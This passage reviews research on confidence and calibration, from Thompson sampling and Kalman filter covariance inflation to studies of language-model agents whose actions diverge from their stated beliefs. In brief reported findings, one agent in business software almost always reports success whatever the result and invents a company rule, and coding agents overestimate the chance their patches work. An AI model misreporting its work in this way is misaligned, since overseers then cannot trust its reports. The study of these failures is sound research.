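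For example, with Δ = 0.1, a million rounds and σ = 4, the agent tries the worse option about 9,900 times and loses about 0.001 a round. We fix σ here only for illustration, since it should grow. Without widening, Fan and Glynn's formula gives about 2,800 tries and a loss of 0.0003 a round. Widening more than triples the loss, but an agent that splits its choices evenly loses far more, 0.05 a round.

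Yan and Zhong widen the draws to get reliable confidence intervals at the end of an experiment rather than to increase reward. Plain Thompson sampling had the lowest regret in their simulations. They explain that it may divide its choices unevenly between equally good options. When both peers in Choi and colleagues' setting were right 50 per cent of the time, polarized choices were therefore harmless and not necessarily a sign of bad exploration.

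### When many small errors add up

An agent can get stuck even if each of its separate beliefs is too wide. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) studies problems in which an option's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The agent has to learn the weights, and the same weights apply to every option, so it also learns about other options when it tries one.

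In one example, the agent assumes that rewards are noisy when they aren't, so it is less sure of each weight than it should be. But the way it chooses between options introduces a small bias into each pair of weights. The agent must then choose between a new option that adds up the biases of all the pairs and an alternative that is worth 0 and gives it no information.

With 10,000 pairs, Hamidi and Bayati's formula gives the agent an average estimate of −5.4 for the new option, whose true value averages 0. The agent's standard deviation for this estimate is only about 0.9, so in a typical run it would try the option about once in a billion rounds, even when the option is the better choice. Hamidi and Bayati prove that regret can keep growing linearly for a number of rounds that is exponential in d. Cautiously labelled claims could mislead an agent in a similar way if it draws a conclusion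 from many claims that err in the same direction.

Widening the beliefs enough prevents this. In *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) widen them by counting each observation as only a fraction α of an observation. With α = 1/d, and under conditions on the rewards and the initial beliefs, regret is at most of order d^(3/2) × √T × ln T. If α doesn't fall as d grows, their upper bound on regret grows exponentially with d.

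They also prove that with this protection, at α = 1/d, regret on some problems is at least of order d^(3/2) × √T, whereas the lowest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee is of order d × √T. That is a factor of √d higher, or 10 for a problem with 100 weights. In Hamidi and Bayati's simulations with 50 weights and randomly generated options, the agent without widening did better than the one with the full amount. Widening protects against rare but very long failures, but it makes the agent do worse in ordinary cases.

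### Weighing a forecast against a new reading

In all these problems, wide beliefs help because they make the agent collect more evidence. But a program that tracks something, such as a vehicle's position, receives readings regardless of how wide its belief is. The width determines how much weight the program gives them.

The standard method is the Kalman filter. It forecasts the position, takes a reading, and moves its estimate part of the way from the forecast to the reading. The weight on the reading is

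w = P ÷ (P + R)

where P is the filter's variance for its own forecast and R is the variance of the noise in the reading. If the forecast's true error variance is V, the new estimate has an error variance of

(1 − w)² × V + w² × R

The table shows the result for V = 4, with accurate readings (R = 1) and very noisy ones (R = 100). The filter uses the correct R in both cases, but its assumptions about its forecast may be wrong.

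| Variance the filter assumes for its forecast (P) | Weight on reading, R = 1 | Error variance, R = 1 | Weight on reading, R = 100 | Error variance, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (too narrow) | 0.01 | 3.92 | 0.0001 | 4.00 |
| 4 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.85 |
| 100 (too wide) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 26.0 |
| 1,600 (too wide) | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 88.6 |

When readings are accurate, an underconfident filter, which greatly overstates the uncertainty of its forecast, does almost as well as the correct one, while an overconfident filter, which greatly understates it, barely improves on the forecast. When readings are noisy, the overconfident filter does better because it keeps a decent forecast that the underconfident filter replaces with a noisy reading.

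The values 0.01 and 1,600 are both wrong by a factor of 400, in opposite directions. The formulas imply that, for equal factors of any size, assuming too large a variance does less harm than assuming too small a variance if V is greater than R, more harm if V is less than R, and the same harm if V equals R.

### Covariance inflation

A variance that is too small can become a lasting problem over many readings. The filter reduces its variance after each reading, which is correct if its model of the movement is good. If the model leaves out some of the movement, the real error grows while the assumed error keeps shrinking, and the readings that could correct the estimate get less and less weight. Engineers call this filter divergence. According to *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), it often results from repeatedly underestimating the error, and the filter may start to ignore observations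 once its assumed variance is far below the readings' variance. Unlike an agent locked in on the worse peer, the filter still receives the evidence it needs but gives it almost no weight.

The problem is common in ensemble Kalman filters, which are used in weather forecasting and similar fields. These run a model many times from slightly different starting points and take the spread of the forecasts as the variance. With few runs, the spread is usually too small. The usual remedy is covariance inflation, deliberately increasing the variance at each step.

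*Ensemble-filtered vortex modeling of strongly disturbed aerodynamic flows* (2020) describes two kinds of inflation. Multiplicative inflation multiplies each forecast's distance from the average by the same factor, and mainly corrects for having too few runs. Additive inflation adds random noise to each forecast, and mainly corrects for errors in the model. *Data assimilation for networks of coupled oscillators* (2023) uses a factor of only 1.001 per step. At that rate, the variance would take almost 700 steps to double if nothing else changed it.

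*Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures* (2018) refers to "erring on the side of caution" because of the danger of divergence. But more inflation is not always better. *Recursive Bayesian Filters for Data Assimilation* (2009) calls the best choice of inflation factor an open question. In an experiment in *Ensemble Kalman filtering with a divided state-space strategy for coupled data assimilation* (2014), inflation did not seem to help once the researchers also used localization, another standard correction for small ensembles. *Controlling overestimation of error covariance in ensemble Kalman filters with sparse observations* (2011) presents a filter that limits the variance, which can also become too large when there are few observations.

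A fixed amount of inflation may also be too little when the filter goes badly wrong. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (2015) therefore proposes adding inflation only when the filter appears to be malfunctioning, and more as the malfunction gets worse. This avoids adding uncertainty when the filter is working well, much as the UCB rule stops exploring once there is enough evidence.

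Low confidence labels, like wide beliefs, are therefore safe when new observations are reliable. Suppose an agent is justifiably 90 per cent sure that a chest is in the bedroom rather than the cellar, and then reads a hint that points to the cellar. If such hints are right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that the chest is in the bedroom falls to 79 per cent, so the agent should still go there. If its label stood for only 60 per cent, the same hint would lower its estimate to 39 per cent and send it to the cellar. If hints are right 99 per cent of the time, the agent will correctly choose the cellar with either label. But an agent that started out 99.9 per cent sure would still put the bedroom at 91 per cent and go to the wrong room.

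## Confidence at the moment of acting: hidden-information chess and related tests

In a Kalman filter or Thompson sampling, a fixed formula turns the program's confidence into its next step, so an error in the confidence has a predictable effect. Language models have no such formula, so a model can state one belief and act on another, or choose its action for reasons unrelated to the belief. To study this, researchers need a task in which the model states a belief at the moment it chooses an action, and in which they can later check whether the belief was true.

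Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a chess variant called Regent Chess. A player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent", which at first is the king. From the fourth turn on, a player can secretly make any other piece the Regent without using up a turn, and can do so again after 15 more moves. Each player therefore sees every piece on the board but may not know which one to capture.

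On every turn, the model gave its move and listed a few squares that might hold the enemy Regent. It gave a probability for each square and assigned the remainder to all the other pieces. It always played against the same simple program. The software logged every transfer, so Joshi could check the probabilities after the game. He left out the opening turns, when the Regent is certain to be the king.

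### One correct capture in 62

The main test was 80 games played by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Joshi chose for its low cost. The model made 62 captures after giving a probability above 0.5 that the piece was the Regent. It was right in none of the 22 captures in the first batch of games and one of the 40 in the second. If its probabilities had been accurate, it would have been right at least 31 times.

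Joshi also calculated a Brier score from the probability that the model gave each piece it captured. In the first batch the score was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for a uniform guess, which gives every remaining enemy piece the same probability. The ratio between the two scores was almost the same in the second batch, about seven to one.

The uniform guess scores well because captures rarely hit the Regent. With 12 enemy pieces left, it gives each piece a probability of 1/12, so a capture that misses scores (1/12)² = 0.007. A model that gave the same piece 0.9 would score 0.81, which is much worse. If the opponent usually had 10 to 16 pieces left, the uniform guess's score of 0.0203 means that only 1 to 2 per cent of captures hit the Regent. High-confidence captures hit it about as rarely, so the model's confidence apparently carried no information about where the Regent was.

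These captures accounted for 99.3 per cent of the difference between the two Brier scores. Joshi takes this as evidence that the model fails specifically when it acts, and is not just overconfident in general. *ConfidenceBench*, a separate test of 15 models, had already found this model to be the worst calibrated. His argument is weak because the results fit general overconfidence at least as well. The Brier score squares errors, so almost any overconfident model would show a similar concentration. When a capture misses, a stated probability of 0.2 adds only 0.04 to the total, while 0.9 adds 0.81. The model also did worse than a uniform guess when Joshi scored every square it named on every turn, whether or not it captured anything.

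Joshi tested four other settings on high-confidence captures only:

| Model and setting | Correct captures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 4,096-token limit | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 16,384-token limit | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

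Flash-Lite did clearly worse than the other three Gemini settings, but the samples are too small to rank those three against one another or against GPT-5 mini. Eight captures are also too few to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident. Its truth rate of 50 per cent would be about right if its stated probabilities were just above 0.5, and the interval around that rate extends to 78.5 per cent.

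### What a wrong capture costs

Captures are a biased sample of the model's beliefs, because a player can take only pieces that the opponent has left exposed, and an exposed piece is less likely to be the Regent. The model could see which pieces were exposed and should have lowered its probabilities, so this bias does not excuse the result of 1 in 62. But the result is weak evidence about the model's beliefs on other turns.

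The task was also extremely hard. No method that Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess after the opening, not even a tracker with access to the game's internal records. When a predictor is given the fact that a transfer has just happened, its top three guesses include the new Regent 83.1 per cent of the time, but the opposing program timed its transfers almost at random. The best available belief was therefore close to uniform, so the model's fault was its high confidence that it had found the Regent, not its failure to find it.

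A capture can be a good move even if the model is wrong about the Regent. Taking an undefended knight is usually good chess, whatever the model believes about the knight. The false belief does harm only if the model gives up something because of it, for example by trading its queen for a pawn it takes to be the Regent. The study shows how wrong the model's confidence was, but Joshi did not measure what the model lost as a result.

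Most captures may have been unrelated to the model's stated belief. In 91 captures, the model had named at least two possible squares for the Regent, and in 67 of them (73.6 per cent) it took a piece on a square it had not named. It had named the square in the other 24 (26.4 per cent), about as often as Joshi would expect by chance (29.2 per cent). The model could list only a few squares, so leaving one out doesn't prove that it had ruled that square out. Joshi's figures are also inconsistent, because he selected captures with at least two named squares but writes that the model had named only one in 17 of the 24.

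In one game, the model gave the Regent a 70 per cent chance of being on one square, 20 per cent on another, and nothing on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and that piece happened to be the Regent. The model won, so a test that recorded only results would have counted this as a success.

The model gave its move and its belief in the same reply, so one may have influenced the other. It could have named a piece as the likely Regent because it was already going to capture that piece. Asking for the belief separately would avoid this, but the answer might then differ from the belief the model had when it moved.

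Many replies were also unusable because they lacked a valid move or a valid set of probabilities. The share of valid replies fell from 85.6 per cent in the first 25 moves to 47.8 per cent in the next 25. In ordinary chess with the same reply format, it fell only to 65.7 per cent, so keeping track of the hidden piece seems to have made the task harder. When Joshi gave the model isolated positions, 89.3 per cent of its replies were valid, compared with 60.9 per cent during whole games. Developers who check an agent's confidence reports on single examples may therefore get too favourable a picture.

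### Coding agents that forecast their own success

A coding agent's confidence matters most when someone has to decide whether to use its work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that typically require changes to several files. For each attempt, other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success:

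- Before the attempt, the forecasting agent could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything.
- During the attempt, it saw the work so far after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the steps.
- After the attempt, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a second version of this review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
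|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

All three models were overconfident before and after the attempt. In the ordinary review of the finished patches, Gemini predicted a success rate of 77 per cent, when the true rate was 22 per cent. Its estimates before the attempt were so close to 100 per cent that they were little use for telling easy tasks from hard ones. Every Brier score that Kaddour and colleagues report for these estimates is above 0.25, so the agents would have scored better by answering 50 per cent each time.

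Confidence fell during the attempt, which the researchers call "cold feet". Three-quarters of the way through, Claude was underconfident by 10 points. The drop was not a useful warning of failure, since Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful attempts and 38 points in failed ones. Its AUROC at that stage was 0.52, barely better than chance. A developer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell below some limit would have interrupted successful and failing attempts about equally often.

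*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

Looking for bugs reduced the estimates by 12 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), so the search improved calibration but did not help identify the bad patches. Rescaling the original estimates would have improved calibration much more. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but these differences could be due to chance.

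In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The agent that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new data, and gave the fix, which later failed, 25 per cent. The lower confidence here resulted from extra checking, which is the reverse of the usual argument for underconfidence, that low confidence leads to extra checking. The search for bugs cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

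The researchers also combined the estimates from before and after the attempt. Taking the lower estimate gave GPT-5.2-Codex a calibration error of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher estimate gave a worse calibration error of 0.44 but a better AUROC of 0.68. Claude's results showed the same pattern. The AUROC values are imprecise with only 100 tasks, but they suggest that the more cautious estimate is not necessarily more useful for deciding which patches to check.

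The overconfidence may arise because agents get more feedback about some mistakes than about others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that carried out tasks in business software and almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right. A wrong field name in its code produced an error message, but a breach of company policy usually did not. For example, the agent once invented a rule that damaged circuit boards must go in the fridge, and its code ran without an error.

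### Settling on an answer early

An agent can also commit to a mistake without stating any confidence. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* looks for signs of this inside the model. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence, then compared the model's activations at the fourth step of each run. When the activations were more alike, the runs tended to vary less in length (correlation −0.35).

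Activations were about as similar across runs on questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer as on questions it nearly always answered correctly. The average similarity was 0.93 for the first group and 0.90 for the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The similarity came largely from the evidence, because runs that retrieve the same documents tend to resemble each other. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that an agent can stop checking.

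The researchers also tried to make the model commit early. At the third step, they either told it to commit to a strategy or gave it neutral text of the same length. The instruction made run length 28 per cent less variable but hardly changed accuracy (90.8 per cent against 90.2), so committing early did no measurable harm in this test. The researchers never observed an agent rejecting evidence that would have corrected it, so the study can't show how often early commitment is premature.

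If agents do settle too early, making their commitments easier to undo helps. *DeepRewind* (2026) presents a research agent that records which claims, plans and parts of a draft depend on each assumption. When new evidence contradicts an assumption, the agent revises only what depended on that assumption.

### Whether actions follow stated beliefs

Whether an agent acts on its beliefs is separate from whether those beliefs are accurate or well calibrated. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated confidence with their behaviour when betting on future events, using tools and responding to users who challenged them. The models' actions often contradicted their stated confidence.

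Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with questions that models could decline to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining earned nothing. The researchers varied λ from 0 to 100 and stated it in the prompt. A model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 91 per cent for a penalty of 10 and 99 per cent for a penalty of 100.

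The models almost never declined, however large the penalty. An explicit instruction to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then calculated how the models would have scored if a program had applied the rule to their stated confidence. These are the results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled for the size of the penalty:

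| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, program applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |

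The rule improved every model's score, but declining every question would have been better still, with a score of 0. The models therefore did not act on their stated confidence, and that confidence was also too high. Of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted most consistently with its stated confidence. It gained the least from the rule because its confidence was often high enough to justify answering.

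A model may also have useful information that it neither reports nor uses. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play a simple game repeatedly against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The prompt gave the payoffs and the results of earlier rounds, so the model could work out how the opponent tended to play. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the network's internal activations.

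Choosing the best action given the probe's estimate would have raised the expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over random play. Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the models directly for their beliefs, which addresses the concern that a probe might extract information the model cannot use.

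Part of the gap came from a preference for the letter A. When the best action was labeled A, the models often chose it with a probability above 0.9, but they chose it much less reliably when it was labeled B. More accurate beliefs would not correct this preference. The prompt also told the models to reply with a single letter, which left little room for reasoning. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

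*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how reasoning affects the belief-action gap, defined as the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action according to its own beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks a key is on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, and finding it is worth 1. If the agent goes right, the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it goes left, the gap is 0, even if the key turns out to be on the right.

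The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door, and they inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. The model's actions fitted its beliefs better when it could reason first, with the average gap between them falling from 0.467 when it had to move immediately to 0.268. But its beliefs seemed less certain after reasoning, as the entropy of the decoded beliefs, which measures how spread out they are, rose from 1.494 to 2.085.

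This is not evidence that doubt improves decisions. The prompt showed the whole maze, including the model's position, so there was nothing to be uncertain about. The higher entropy may only mean that the probes decoded the activations less accurately after reasoning. In situations outside the probes' training data, their accuracy on the model's exact position fell from 34.8 per cent before reasoning to 13.1 per cent after it.

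The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because some of the fall in the gap may reflect better estimates of what the model valued. Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's values separately before and after reasoning. The values inferred before reasoning predicted only 29.2 per cent of its moves in new situations, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions. Those inferred after reasoning predicted 45.2 per cent.

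The researchers also asked the model directly about its surroundings. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. In the decisions that the researchers tracked, the model's preferred move changed 682 times during its reasoning, but one of its reports also changed from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of these cases. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

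Written text can still strongly affect what the model does. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, it switched to that move in at least 62.5 per cent of cases, and in every case where it had been less than 70 per cent sure of the move it would eventually make. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6 per cent. But the effective sentence recommended an action, whereas a label such as "possible" only describes a belief, and the model still has to work out how to act on it.

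The link between belief and action can be fairly strong. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four model settings on descriptions of patients in four medical tasks. In separate conversations, each model stated the probability of an illness and decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected everything the model knew, also knowing its decision should not improve predictions of who was ill.

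The decision carried extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, but the effect was small for the stronger models. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. In a second test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether decisions shifted consistently towards those suited to a sick patient as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations, and only one combination clearly violated the pattern.

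There is also some direct evidence that doubt leads to checking. In further tests on the puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues found that all three models they examined asked more questions when their stated beliefs were more spread out. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 22.3 per cent of the turns where its human partner had placed the wrong piece and on 11.1 per cent of the others. The argument for underconfidence depends on doubt leading to this kind of checking, but the effect was weak, because GPT-5 usually asked nothing even when its partner had placed the wrong piece.

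### When the agent ignores the label

A hedge protects an agent only if it changes what the agent does. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) makes the same point about uncertainty estimates in robots and computer-using agents.

In the two-box game with γ = 0.95, suppose the likelier box holds the prize with probability 0.6. Checking earns 0.95 and committing earns 0.60 on average, so an agent that commits loses an average of 0.35 relative to checking. Suppose the agent follows its label in only one case out of five and otherwise commits out of habit. A weak label prevents the loss in that one case, so the average loss falls from 0.35 to 0.28. If the agent never follows its labels, the loss stays at 0.35 however much it hedges.

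An agent that ignores its confidence labels also avoids the usual harm from underconfidence, because weak labels don't cause needless checks. It may still check needlessly for other reasons. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports models that ask for help even when doing so is certain to lower their score.

These results come mostly from models that were not trained to act on their stated confidence. Agent-BRACE's policy may respond to the labels much more, because it learns to play from the labelled list. But if a planner treats a probable claim as a fact, the label disappears before the agent acts.

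A person or a program can also use labels that the agent ignores. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 nano stated the lowest average confidence of the ten models. It still scored worse than the much more confident Gemini 3 Flash when it made its own decisions, but it had the best score of all ten when a program applied the rule to the same stated confidence.
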